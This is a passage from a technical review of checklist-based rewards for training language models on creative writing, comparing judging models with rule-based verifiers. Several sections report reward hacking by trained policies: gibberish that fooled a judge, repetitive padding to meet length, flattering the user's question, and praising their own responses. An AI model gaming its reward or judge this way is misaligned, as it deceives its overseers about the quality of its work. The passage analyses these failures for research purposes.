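WritingBench, a benchmark of 1,000 requests ranging from legal documents to literature, supplied the main test. The score of the smaller policy (4 billion parameters) rose by 0.182, from 0.681 to 0.863, and that of the larger (8 billion) by 0.158, from 0.713 to 0.871. For the smaller policy, the researchers also tested each stage separately:

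| Training | Overall | Literature and art |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.681 | 0.64 |
| Imitation without checklists | 0.725 | 0.66 |
| Imitation with checklists written in one call | 0.719 | 0.65 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 0.766 | 0.78 |
| Imitation with three-step checklists | 0.816 | 0.77 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 0.863 | 0.84 |

The three-step checklists beat the directly generated ones by 0.097, both before and after reinforcement learning. This is the best evidence that the way a checklist is built matters for writing. The exact reason is unclear, because the construction method also determined which responses the policy imitated and what guidance it received during the test.

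In the table, using the checklist as a reward contributed about a quarter of the improvement overall, and about a third in literature and art. Of the total gain of 0.182, imitation alone accounts for 0.044, adding the three-step checklists to imitation for 0.091, and reinforcement learning with the checklist as the reward for 0.047.

A specialised critic model produced these scores, so the researchers also had the writing assessed by four other language models and four human experts, who didn't know which model had written what. The experts' average score rose from 0.546 to 0.708 for the smaller policy and from 0.592 to 0.741 for the larger. The four language models and the expert panel all ranked the larger policy first and put both policies above their untrained versions.

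The result for literature is less certain. Scores by domain are available from three of the language models, and in all three sets both trained policies scored lowest in literature and art. In two of those sets, the smaller policy also scored below LongWriter-Zero-32B, a larger specialist model, in that domain. The human experts also scored against the benchmark's criteria, so their assessment was not independent of a checklist.

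### What changes when the writer sees the checklist

In most of the methods described so far, only the judge receives the checklist. *Writer-R1* attaches it to the request given to the policy, both during training and afterwards. The user supplies only the request, and a second small model, RubricGen-4B, writes the checklist before the policy starts writing.

Showing the policy the criteria makes learning easier, because it doesn't have to discover by trial that an unresolved ending earns points. It only has to learn to carry out the criteria, and that skill transfers to other prompts. But a policy that is told the keeper's decision should follow from the letter may only learn to follow a longer brief, whereas working that out unprompted requires learning something about stories.

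There is evidence that much of the benefit comes from the brief. In a separate experiment, several models revised their drafts using checklist-based feedback, without further training. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 0.796 when it answered directly, 0.864 after up to four revisions guided by RubricGen-4B's criteria, and 0.838 with human-curated criteria. Generated criteria also matched or beat human-curated ones for two other DeepSeek models, but human-curated ones were better for LongCat-Flash-Chat.

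Differences between the tasks may explain the apparent conflict between this result and the large advantage that Zhang and colleagues found for human criteria. Criteria that prompt a useful revision need not be the ones that best separate two finished answers. In addition, a model scored the revised texts, and it may have given higher scores for qualities that another model would list as criteria.

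WritingBench also scores each response on criteria specific to the request. A checklist generated from the same request will probably resemble those criteria, so a policy given the checklist may have a fair approximation of what it will be scored on. Testing the trained policy without the checklist would show how much it had learned about writing itself, but the training comparisons leave the checklist in place.

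### When scoring fails

*Writer-R1* assigns a reward of 0.4 if the judge's output contains no valid score. This keeps training running, but it can skew the update because each draft's advantage depends on the other rewards in its group. Suppose seven of eight drafts score 0.8 and the judge fails on the eighth. The failed draft gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38. Without the failure, all eight would probably have tied, and the software would have sampled a new group. Instead, the policy learns to avoid a draft that the judge didn't score. If most drafts scored below 0.4, the default reward would favor the failed draft.

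Occasional random failures by the judge should average out. Failures that were more common on a particular kind of text, such as very long or oddly formatted stories, would do more harm because the policy would learn to produce more or less of that kind.

### Learning criteria from preferences

Developers already have large collections of paired answers in which one is marked as better. *OpenRubrics*, by Liu, Xu and colleagues, uses these pairs to produce checklists. A language model receives the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one, and writes criteria that explain the difference. Some criteria are hard rules that the prompt states, and others are principles that it only implies.

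One prompt asks for the negative form of "I was delighted to hear from you." In the preferred answer, the writer was not delighted, while in the rejected one, the writer did not hear from the person at all. Both are negative sentences, so both satisfy the hard rule. Comparing them yields the principle that the rewrite should otherwise preserve the original meaning.

The researchers then give each list of criteria back to the model and discard the list if it doesn't lead the model to the recorded preference. They use the remaining lists to train two models, one that writes criteria from a prompt alone and one that uses them to choose between answers. The 8-billion-parameter system averaged 70.1 across a set of preference benchmarks. The best comparable judge scored 61.7, and the same base model, only prompted to write and apply criteria, scored 57.7.

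This approach takes little extra work where preference data already exist, but the principles can reflect the biases and omissions in those data. If people chose the longer story because it was longer, the model may produce a principle about richness of detail, and the filter will keep it because it predicts their choice. Comparing two answers also can't reveal a quality that both lack.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, go further with a system called Rubric-ARM. It trains the criterion writer and the judge by reinforcement learning. Apart from a bonus to the judge for correct format, both get the same reward:

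R = 1 if the judge's choice matches the recorded preference, and 0 otherwise

Training alternates between the judge and the criterion writer. The judge trains first, on a stored set of checklists, and the criterion writer then trains against a fixed judge. This order is used because changes in the checklists early in training would otherwise make the judge's training signal too noisy. The method averaged 74.8 on the preference benchmarks, compared with 70.1 for *OpenRubrics*.

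Xu and colleagues cite creative writing as a motivation, but most of their benchmarks test chat and instruction following. The reward also favours any criterion that helps this particular judge guess correctly, whether or not a human reader would recognise it as a reason. Chen and colleagues describe a related method whose gains came from comparing the two answers rather than from the content of the criteria. A rise in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the criteria have improved.

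### Splitting and filtering criteria

Shen and colleagues at Meta split overly broad criteria, as *RuACT* does. In their method, recursive rubric decomposition, a model reads the prompt and eight sample responses, then writes initial criteria. The method splits any criterion that more than two of the eight responses satisfy, then drops new criteria that repeat existing ones or point in the wrong direction. The cycle stops after 15 rejected proposals. The average list grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

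The mathematical argument treats each criterion as a noisy vote on which response is better. Under the paper's assumptions, the chance of a wrong overall verdict is at most

exp(−Ξ/2), where Ξ = (w·μ)² / (wᵀΣw)

Here w holds the weights, μ measures how strongly each criterion tends to favour the better response, and Σ records how noisy the votes are and how far their errors coincide. In the simplest case, m criteria have equal weights, the same μ, the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ between any two errors. Then

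Ξ = (μ²/σ²) × m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Going from 7 criteria to 20 nearly triples Ξ if the errors are independent, but raises it by only 9% if they have a correlation of 0.5. In the correlated case, adding even more criteria would raise Ξ little further. For example, twenty criteria that all measure how vivid the prose is are little better than seven. The researchers therefore estimate the correlations from the judge's verdicts and give less weight to correlated criteria.

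The experiment supports each part of the argument. On the hard questions where prompt-only criteria had cut GPT-4o's accuracy to 42.9%, criteria written from sample responses raised it to 66.8%. Splitting and filtering the criteria raised it to 70.0%, and the new weights raised it to 73.3%. On human choices between chatbot answers, criteria written from samples gave 64.7%, still below the 67.1% GPT-4o achieved on its own. Splitting and filtering raised this to 71.2%, and the new weights to 73.7%.

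The choice of sample responses mattered even more. When a small Llama model replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro as one of the two sources of responses, accuracy on the hard questions fell from 73.3% to 60.3%. Weak drafts fail even broad criteria, so they don't reveal that those criteria are too broad to separate good drafts. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* got good results with drafts from small models, but it used them to find failures, which are common in weak drafts.

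As a training reward, the method raised one small model's measured reward by up to 160%, compared with 10–20% for earlier checklists. That increase is weak evidence by itself, since training is supposed to raise the reward. Better evidence is that the trained models also scored highest among the methods compared on a general benchmark and a medical one.

The direction filter may work poorly for fiction. It discards criteria that favour a weak model's responses over GPT-4o's, on the assumption that the stronger model is better in every respect. If GPT-4o writes more polished stories but uses more stock phrases, the filter could discard the criterion that penalises stock phrases.

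### Are finer criteria better?

Dhole and Agichtein tested how specific criteria should be, using medical conversations. Judges scored a good and a bad answer with no criteria, with 5 general ones, with 37 shared across many conversations, or with criteria that physicians had written for that conversation. The conversation-specific criteria identified the good answer most often, while the broader ones produced many ties. However, they made the bad answers by telling a model to satisfy criteria from unrelated conversations. Specific criteria catch such answers easily, but two competent drafts of the same story would differ less obviously.

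Vague criteria are hard to judge reliably. Shan and Shao report that judges agree only moderately with people on broad qualities such as helpfulness, even with written descriptions of each performance level. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) is 0.3 to 0.4, which means that, if there are no ties, judges and people order about two in three pairs the same way.

But splitting a vague criterion can distort the reward. In the lighthouse checklist, showing the motive through action is worth 2 points out of 10. Suppose a model replaces it with three items worth 2 points each: the keeper's actions reveal a motive, the reader can infer why the keeper acts, and the keeper's behaviour expresses his or her inner state. Almost any story that meets one will meet all three, so motive now earns 6 points out of 14, about double its original share, although nobody chose to give it more weight. When Shen and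 colleagues let the splitting continue until 20 rejections instead of 15, which added too many items, accuracy fell from 70.0% to 66.3% with equal weights but barely changed with correlation-adjusted weights.

Narrow criteria create a different problem, because the policy can satisfy their wording and miss their purpose. A judge has some discretion in applying "has a sensory image that matters to the plot" but none in applying "mentions the smell of lamp oil in the first paragraph". The policy can meet the second criterion by adding one clause, which may not improve the story. That criterion also penalises every good story that opens differently. This matters more for fiction, where good responses to a prompt can have little in common, than for a medical answer, where there may be one correct dose.

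Training may also favour the narrow items. Rao and Callison-Burch did a small training run on instruction following, using criteria written by experts. Style, phrasing and format improved most, while some criteria about content and facts remained unmet. The average training score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data and then declined.

The number of criteria seems to be the wrong thing to optimise. *Writer-R1* cuts 15 to 20 candidates down to 5 to 8, while Shen and colleagues expand about 7 into 20, and both improve on lists written in one step. Both also remove overlap and give the judge more distinctions to draw, *Writer-R1* by defining levels within each dimension and Shen and colleagues by adding items. For fiction, levels seem safer because they can separate a clumsy ending from a superb one without prescribing what happens.

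The right level of detail also depends on the judge. Shan and Shao cite recent work suggesting that small judges need more precise criteria than large ones. A developer who uses a small judge to save money may therefore have to spell out what it means for an ending to "follow from" the letter, which gives the policy more wording to satisfy literally.

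## How does a judging model compare with a rule-based verifier?

A criterion precise enough for a small judging model may also be precise enough for a program, which would make the judge unnecessary. On the lighthouse checklist, this is true of one of the seven criteria, the length requirement of 800 to 1,000 words. A program can check it by counting words, once somebody has decided how to treat hyphens and the title.

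For three more criteria, code can test something close to what the developer wants. It can search for quotation marks to detect dialogue, but some novelists write speech without them. It can count pronouns to check for second-person narration, but a first-person narrator addressing a daughter also uses "you" constantly, and a true second-person story still needs "she" for other characters. It can match the draft against a list of stock phrases, but it misses any that aren't on the list. Code can barely test the remaining three criteria, because no text pattern shows that an ending is unresolved, that an action reveals a motive or that an image matters to the plot.

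Code can therefore check 1 of the checklist's 10 points exactly and approximate another 4. Suppose a developer rewarded only those 5 points, and the approximations were correct. Drafts A and C would score 1.0, B 0.8 and D 0.6, with advantages of +0.90, +0.90, −0.30 and −1.51. Training would discourage B because of a line of dialogue, even though B is the best draft on the full checklist.

A rule-based verifier exactly measures a proxy for the property the developer cares about, such as whether a story's ending is unresolved. A judging model is used to assess that property directly, but some of its judgments are wrong.

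| | Rule-based verifier | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Same draft, same verdict | Verdict can vary between runs |
| Cost per draft | Close to nothing | Seconds of processor time |
| Usual error | Rejects good work in an unexpected form | Accepts work that falls short |
| What it can check | Counts, patterns, known answers | Almost anything a question can express |
| How the policy games it | Passes the test by another route | Writes text that the judge overrates |

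### Repeatability and cost

A judging model's verdict can depend on chance and on irrelevant details of the request, whereas a rule-based word count does not. When Jia and colleagues showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet pairs of texts in both orders, it gave the first text the higher score about 60% of the time.

Two rule-based verifiers written for the same purpose can disagree. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. One of these studies gave four configurations of common mathematics checkers the same correct answers, rewritten in equivalent forms. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. Rerunning any one checker would not have revealed the problem.

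A judging model takes far more computation than a rule-based verifier. *VerIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) used a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model as the judge while training a policy to follow instructions. On eight high-end processors, the judge took about 180 seconds to grade a batch of 512 responses, or roughly 80% of each training step. That is 2.8 processor-seconds per response, even though the judge assessed all its criteria in one call. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on 130,000 of the larger model's assessments. The smaller judge needed about a twelfth of the processor time, but the policy trained with it scored 80.0 on IFEval, compared with 84.5 for the policy trained with the larger judge.

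### Errors in both directions

Peng and colleagues also tested how often code and a judge could pick which of two responses followed an instruction better. When the worse response broke only a rule about length, format or keywords, code picked correctly 60.6% of the time and the judge 31.5%. When it failed only on style or content, code was right 13.2% of the time and the judge 48.1%. The figures are low presumably because a tie counted as a failure. Judges did particularly badly on length and keywords, which require counting.

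The judge's weakness at counting mattered less in training. A policy trained with code for the countable constraints and a judge for the rest scored 84.5 on IFEval. With the judge checking everything, the score was 81.7, and with code alone it was 74.7. On CFBench, which covers a wider range of constraints, the scores were 72, 70 and 59. Removing the judge therefore hurt much more than removing the code. This is partly because about 78% of the constraints in the training data needed a judge. In a checklist for fiction, the share would probably be at least as large.

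Rule-based verifiers also make mistakes in mathematics, a subject that suits them. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three popular verifiers on mathematics answers. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on a harder set of problems. A verifier may, for example, reject "180 minutes" because the reference answer is "3 hours". The verifiers missed a larger share of correct answers when stronger models wrote them.

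The researchers then had a small judge review only the answers that the rule had rejected. The trained policy's average score on mathematics tests rose from 55.0 to 57.3, and training took 25.7% longer. This works because the rule's acceptances are reliable, but it sometimes rejects correct answers. For a ban on dialogue, the judge should probably review the drafts that the rule passes instead, because quotation marks around speech are good evidence of a violation, but their absence is only weak evidence that a draft has no dialogue.

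Gupta and Joshi describe a simple measure of how much errors weaken a pass-or-fail reward. Let ρ⁺ be the chance of accepting a bad response and ρ⁻ the chance of rejecting a good one. If the errors are random, the gap in average reward between good and bad responses shrinks from 1 to

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

On one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based verifier accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the right ones, so J (one minus the sum of the two error rates) was about 0.90. A judging model accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones, for a J of about 0.50. As long as J is positive, a lower value should slow training but not change its direction. The policy learns nothing useful if J is zero and learns the wrong thing if J is negative.

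Errors that depend on the text are more dangerous, because the policy can learn to trigger them. In an arithmetic experiment that Gupta and Joshi report, the checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python". The policy's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker.

### Gaming a rule and gaming a judge

A policy can game a rule wherever the proxy differs from the goal. In the lighthouse story, for example, it could keep the conversation and drop the quotation marks. Gupta and Joshi cite an automated attacker that looked for wrong program fixes that would still pass the tests, and found one for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. Trained policies also exploit such gaps. On a logic benchmark that asked for a general rule, the checker tested only whether each case got the right label, and one model listed the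 labels case by case, without finding a rule, on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

A judging model can also be fooled by nonsense. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small judge on labelled mathematics verdicts, which made it more accurate on a fixed test. When they used it to supply rewards, the training reward surged after about 450 steps, but GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy later fell steeply. The policy had learned to produce outputs such as a single opening brace or a long stretch of gibberish, which the judge accepted as correct answers, a weakness that the fixed test had not revealed.

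Loopholes in a rule-based verifier are usually easier to find and close than those in a judging model, because a developer can read the verifier's program. A judging model's loopholes may stay hidden until training produces outputs that exploit them.

### RLR3: choosing a method for each criterion

A checklist lets the developer choose a rule or a judging model for each criterion. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, from Huawei, does this for questions about images in its RLR3 method. Several advanced models each draft a checklist, and another step merges the drafts. If a criterion concerns a value that a program can compare, the checklist names one of six programs to check it. These programs handle text, mathematical expressions, times, lists, and boxes or points in an image.

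For these criteria, a language model finds the relevant value in the response, and the program compares it with the correct one. For all other criteria, a judge awards 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers forbid having the model extract "true" for a statement such as "the response correctly describes the man's hat" and the program confirm that "true" equals "true", because the result would still be a judge's opinion.

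RLR3 also hides the correct value from the model that extracts values, which might otherwise copy it. Neither that model nor the judge sees the image, because a model that can work out the answer may credit a response that never gave it. One question asked which part of a power plant uses coal and water to make steam, and the response described the process at length without naming the boiler. The extracting model found no answer, so the program scored the response 0, while a judge gave it full credit because the description fitted a boiler.

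The scores then need adjusting, since some criteria barely separate the responses. In a transcription task, a response with one mistake and another with ten may both score above 0.9. RLR3 therefore stretches each criterion's scores across the group before combining them:

s′ = ℓ + (u − ℓ)(s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min)

Here s is a response's score on the criterion, and s_min and s_max are the lowest and highest scores in the group. The lower limit ℓ is 0.5 if every response reaches a set threshold, and 0 otherwise. The upper limit u is 1 if at least one response exceeds the threshold, and 0.5 otherwise. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.90, 0.94 and 0.98 become 0.50, 0.75 and 1.00. The limits prevent the best response in a group from getting full marks when every response failed. The software then adds up the weighted scores and applies the gate for essential criteria described earlier.

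The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter model on three collections of image questions and tested it on 15 benchmarks. Its average score was 73.5 before training. Rewarding only the final answer raised it to 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 on the three collections, while RLR3 raised it to 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2, an advantage of 0.8 to 1.7 points. The comparison doesn't show how much of that advantage came from choosing a method for each criterion, because the researchers didn't train a model with a judge scoring every criterion on the same checklists.

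They did test the parts of the scoring system separately. They collected 1,000 ordinary responses and built 1,000 flawed ones, then measured how often each version of the system gave undeserved credit to the flawed ones:

| Version | Accuracy on ordinary responses | Undeserved credit: no final answer | Off topic | Wrong but plausible | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 95.0% | 11.5% | 1.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
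| Models see the image | 94.9% | 14.1% | 2.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Models see the correct values | 94.6% | 15.7% | 1.9% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No comparison by program | 95.3% | 15.1% | 1.9% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

On ordinary responses, the versions perform almost equally well, with the one without programs slightly ahead. The safeguards help mainly with responses that appear to deserve credit but don't. Training would reinforce such responses, so small differences between the versions could grow, but the researchers did not test this by training a policy with each version. Even the full system gave undeserved credit on 18% of the adversarial checks.

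About 61% of the criteria in the data used to train RLR3's scoring model were assigned to programs, and the share would be far smaller for a story's checklist. Separating extraction from comparison could still help with a criterion such as the ban on dialogue. A model could list every line of speech in the draft, with or without quotation marks, and a program could check that the list is empty. The developer could then inspect the list. Limiting the evidence a judge sees could also help with fiction. A judge deciding whether the keeper's actions reveal a motive should not see an outline that states the motive, because the judge may then read the motive into the draft.

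### Hybrid rewards for writing

In *LongWriter-Zero*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write texts of thousands of words, using three rewards that together combined rules with a learned score.

For the length reward, a language model reads the request and predicts a suitable range, which is 1,800 to 2,200 words for a 2,000-word essay. A draft within the range scores 1, and a shorter draft scores its length divided by the lower limit, so 900 words score 0.5. Drafts above the range lose credit gradually. The format reward checks that the output contains one planning section followed by one finished text, and it penalises repetition. A scalar reward model provides the quality reward without using a checklist.

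The software calculates an advantage for each reward separately and then averages them:

A = (A_length + A_quality + A_format) / 3

Without normalisation, the reward with the widest spread would dominate. If the length scores in a group ran from 0.3 to 1.0 and the quality scores from 0.70 to 0.74, a plain sum would mostly reward length. Normalising gives both scores the same influence, even though the differences in quality are trivial.

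With these rewards, the model's rating rose from 200 to over 600 on Arena-Write, a set of 100 writing requests on which a judge compares each response with those of other models. Training the model further on books and reports beforehand, and having it plan before writing, brought the rating to 1,447. Wu and colleagues did not remove the rewards one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed. On WritingBench, the model led or tied in all six domains except literature and art, where it scored 8.4 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 8.6.

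The policy gamed both the rule and the learned score. It reached the required length by repeating passages with slight changes that the repetition penalty missed. It raised its score from the quality model by using stock openings such as "Early morning..." and adding sophisticated-sounding words that the text didn't need. Wu and colleagues say that stronger checks reduced these behaviors but did not eliminate them.

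An average also lets a well-written draft make up for breaking an instruction. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RLMR*, prevent this by subtracting a penalty from every draft that breaks a constraint. The penalty is just large enough to put all such drafts below the group's average:

δ = (n·r_max + n·γ − Σ r_i) / (n − k)

Here n is the number of drafts, k is the number that break a constraint, r_max is the highest quality score among those k drafts, and γ is the minimum amount by which each of them must fall below the average reward. Suppose three of four lighthouse stories exceed the word limit and have quality scores of 9, 5 and 5 out of 10, while the fourth keeps to the limit and also scores 5. If the reward were the average of quality (on a scale from 0 to 1) and compliance (0 or 1), the stories would get 0.45, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75. Their mean is 0.425, so training would slightly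 reinforce the best overlong story. With γ set to 1, the penalty is 16 points, so the rewards become −7, −11, −11 and 5, and training reinforces only the story that kept to the limit.

The experiments support combining the quality and constraint rewards. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on quality alone lowered its score on ComplexBench, a test of complicated instructions, from 74.8 to 68.4 and lengthened its responses to more than 1,400 tokens on average. Training on constraints alone raised that score to 83.9 but lowered its WritingBench score from 6.14 to 5.73. A plain average of the two rewards gave 73.9 on ComplexBench and 7.13 on WritingBench, while the penalty method gave 79.0 and 7.93. Liao and colleagues tried only equal weights in the plain average, so a better-chosen weight might have narrowed the gap. Their constraint checker was also a language model. It wrote and applied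 its own checklist, even for word limits, which code could have checked exactly.

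## What has training on checklist scores done for creative writing?

Liao and colleagues found that rewarding only quality, as measured by their learned score, can make a policy worse at following instructions. Quality and instruction following also conflict when checklists supply the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of this conflict. Its method, Rubicon, scores each draft individually.

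### Rubicon

Researchers at Ant Group and Zhejiang University built a bank of more than 10,000 checklists, some written by human experts, some by language models, and some by the two together. The checklists were written first, and the researchers then chose or generated prompts to fit them, which reverses the usual order.

Training used only about 5,000 prompts, drawn from a private collection of more than 900,000 items. To choose them, the researchers had the untrained policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, answer candidate prompts and had judges score the answers. They dropped prompts whose answers scored very high, which left little to learn, and prompts whose answers scored very low, which were often faulty.

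The checklists vary widely. Some are short programs that check, for instance, whether a text contains the word "education". With another, for creative and empathetic tasks, a judge scores three broad qualities: genuine connection with the reader, real insight, and composition. The researchers then adjust the weighted sum in several ways. One adjustment gives less credit for each further improvement on a single quality, so a fifth striking image in the lighthouse story would add less to the score than the first.

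When the researchers trained one copy of the model only on creativity and empathy, its score fell by 5.9 points on IFEval and by 6.0 on Collie, a test of writing under constraints. A copy trained only on instruction following lost 2.2 points on EQ-Bench3, which tests emotional intelligence. They call this the seesaw effect. To limit it, they trained the final model in two stages, first on instructions and fixed checklists, then on open-ended and creative tasks with criteria written for each prompt.

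The results for the final model, Rubicon-preview, were as follows:

| Test | Subject | Before | After | Change | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative Writing v3 | Fiction | 77.82 | 81.89 | +4.07 | 80.10 |
| WritingBench | Many kinds of writing | 75.65 | 80.11 | +4.46 | 74.08 |
| Judgemark v2 | Judging fiction | 56.20 | 69.20 | +13.00 | 61.30 |
| EQ-Bench3 | Emotional intelligence | 73.35 | 79.55 | +6.20 | 75.60 |
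| IFEval | Formal instructions | 83.55 | 81.70 | −1.85 | 81.89 |
| Collie | Writing under constraints | 35.77 | 40.27 | +4.50 | 42.69 |
| IFScale | Many instructions at once | 54.68 | 60.79 | +6.11 | 60.92 |
| **Average** | | 65.29 | 70.50 | +5.21 | 68.08 |

These are good results for a model with 30 billion parameters, since DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion. But more than a third of the average gain comes from Judgemark, which tests how well a model judges stories rather than how well it writes them. Without Judgemark, the average gain is 3.9 points. Scores on the two writing tests rose by a little over 4 points each.

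The researchers also report that the model kept its general abilities. Its average scores stayed roughly the same, but some individual scores changed by more than four points. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a math competition, rose from 77.5 to 81.7, while its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 63.8 to 59.4.

How much the checklists contributed to the improvement is less clear. The researchers compared Rubicon-preview with its own starting point, so the gains also reflect the choice of prompts and the order of training. A comparison with a model trained on the same prompts with plain ratings would have separated the checklists' effect from those factors. The evidence for training in two stages has a similar gap, because the paper gives scores for the two specialised copies but none for a copy trained on everything at once.

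*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) independently retested the released model. The model beat its base model on several open-ended tests but did worse on the instruction-following tests IFEval and IFBench. This supports the general pattern, and the two-stage schedule therefore seems to reduce the conflict without removing it.

*QUBRIC* (2026) designed prompts and checklists together and used them to train GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, where a judge compares each response with one from a baseline model, its score rose from 40.2 to 45.4 after 50 training steps and to 51.6 after 90. The total gain of 11.4 points was larger than the gains on difficult general prompts (4.8) and legal problems (6.9). Together with the smaller gains on fiction in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* and the gains in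 *Writer-R1*, this result makes it fairly clear that checklist training raises the scores that judges give to creative writing.

### Praise for the question, praise for the answer

In Rubicon's early runs, which targeted only a few abilities, the policy quickly learned to exploit particular criteria, and the reward jumped without any real improvement. The researchers went through responses with suspiciously high rewards and sorted the tricks they found. They based a defence on two of them: opening with praise for the user's question and commenting favourably on the response itself.

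From then on, a separate check looked for opening praise of the question and for statements praising the response itself, and any response it flagged got a reward of zero. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues call the check a deterministic filter, but the version they publish is a set of instructions for a language model. The model checks whether the first sentence praises the question, then searches the rest for statements such as "this is a high-quality response". "This is a great question" counts as a violation, but "Artificial intelligence is an interesting field" doesn't, because it praises the subject rather than the question.

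The researchers report that the check prevented the sudden jumps in reward and let them train for longer. They give no figures for how often the policy gamed the judge before and after they added the check.

A filter like this works on text around the story, so it does not stop a model from raising its score within the story, for example with imagery that sounds profound. The researchers' own samples show this problem. Their checklist for a "plain narrative" style rewards short sentences, restraint and concrete detail, and penalises anything artificial. To illustrate the result, they print an answer to a question about when the writer had felt most alive. The untrained model had replied that it has no such experiences. The trained model gave a more engaging answer, but one that few editors would call plain. It invented a solo trek through the Alps and included the sentence "My body was a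 symphony of ache".

Another sample is the opening of a story about a lighthouse keeper who finds a message in a bottle. Both the untrained and the trained model name the keeper Elias, set the scene in a storm, put a serpent on the bottle's wax seal and have the message cast doubt on the light. The trained version has a more dramatic rhythm, with several one-line paragraphs at the end. One pair of samples is weak evidence, but in this pair training changed the story's style much more than its content.

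### What developers say about their own models

Technical reports from AI companies cover much larger models than these experiments, but they rarely test one part of the training at a time.

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes checklist rewards in unusual detail. Kimi K2 first learned to judge responses from human preference data. During reinforcement learning, it ranked its own responses by comparing them in pairs against several checklists. It could weigh most criteria against its own judgment of quality, so the ranking did not come from a fixed sum of checklist scores.

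Moonshot lists three core criteria: clarity and relevance, natural and engaging conversation, and an objective tone without flattery. These describe a good chat assistant, and none of them concerns plot, character or imagery. Its staff also wrote checklists for particular kinds of request. These checklists may cover fiction, but Moonshot's report doesn't include them.

Two further rules, meant to stop gaming, bar a response from opening with a compliment to the user or explaining why it is good. Rubicon's filter targets almost exactly the same two behaviours, and the second resembles the self-justifying additions that Jia and colleagues saw in creative writing. Since separate teams identified the same behaviours, such gaming is probably a common result of letting a model judge open-ended text.

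Moonshot admits that its checklists may favour responses that sound confident, even when the question is ambiguous. The rules discourage hedges such as "I might be wrong", and the core criteria reward a single clear answer, so the model may overstate its certainty. Moonshot is discussing answers to questions, but the same preference could plausibly hurt a story whose narrator is meant to be unsure.

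During training, Moonshot kept updating the judge with results from tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics. The idea is that staying accurate on those tasks will also improve its judgment elsewhere. The description of the method reports no test of this on fiction, and it isn't obvious why skill at spotting a wrong proof would help a judge recognise a weak ending. Shan and Shao warn that systems whose criteria change along with the policy risk feedback loops, in which the policy comes to depend on one evaluator's views. A model that judges its own drafts runs a similar risk.

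Kimi K2 won 85.0% of its creative writing comparisons in Arena-Hard, against 72.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 68.5% for Claude Opus 4. On the benchmark's difficult general prompts, it won only 54.5%, less than Claude Opus 4 with 59.7%. So it was particularly strong in creative writing, at least by the judging model's ratings.

An independent blog post, *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025), credits the checklists for this strength. That is a reasonable guess, but Moonshot also made sampling more random early in training to encourage variety in creative writing and complex reasoning, and mixed hand-picked examples of good text into the training. Moonshot's report doesn't include results for a version of Kimi K2 trained without checklists, so nobody outside the company can say which of these changes mattered.

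Shan and Shao's account of GLM-5 needs similar caution. *GLM-5* (2026), from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, lists creativity and related qualities as criteria for role-playing. It describes using these criteria, along with human checks, to filter examples that the model then imitated, but it doesn't describe using them as a reward.

The GLM-5 team combined three kinds of reward for reinforcement learning on writing, role-playing and other general tasks: rules, reward models that give a score directly, and judging models that write assessments. They report that the scoring models vary less from one run to the next than the judging models but are easier to game. They also added responses by skilled human writers as examples of style because, they argue, a model trained only on model-written text drifts towards prose that is wordy, formulaic and recognisably machine-made. If that is right,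 a judging model is unlikely to correct the drift, because its preferences come from much the same kind of text.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes how the model gave itself feedback on open-ended questions, voting several times to make the verdict more reliable. On RewardBench, taking the majority of six votes raised its accuracy from 87.0% to 89.6%. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) separately compares the newer model with Gemini 3.1 Pro on Chinese creative writing. Such comparisons are useful to customers, but the products differ in so many ways that a win can't be traced to the reward used in training.

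### How WritingBench produces a score

Most of the gains above are in scores given by a judging model, so their meaning depends on how the benchmark works. WritingBench, which both Rubicon and *Writer-R1* used, is the best documented. *WritingBench* (Wu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with 1,239 requests in six domains, of which only 242, about a fifth, belong to literature and art. The rest include legal documents, financial reports, lesson plans and advertising, so a higher overall score doesn't necessarily mean better fiction.

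A language model reads the request and writes five criteria for it, each with a name, a description and an explanation of what different scores mean. A judge then scores the response from 1 to 10 on each criterion and gives a reason for each score. The final score is the average of the five.

Using a large commercial model as the judge is expensive, so the researchers trained a small one, which they call the critic. It started as a 7-billion-parameter model and learned its standards from 50,000 examples of scoring by larger language models.

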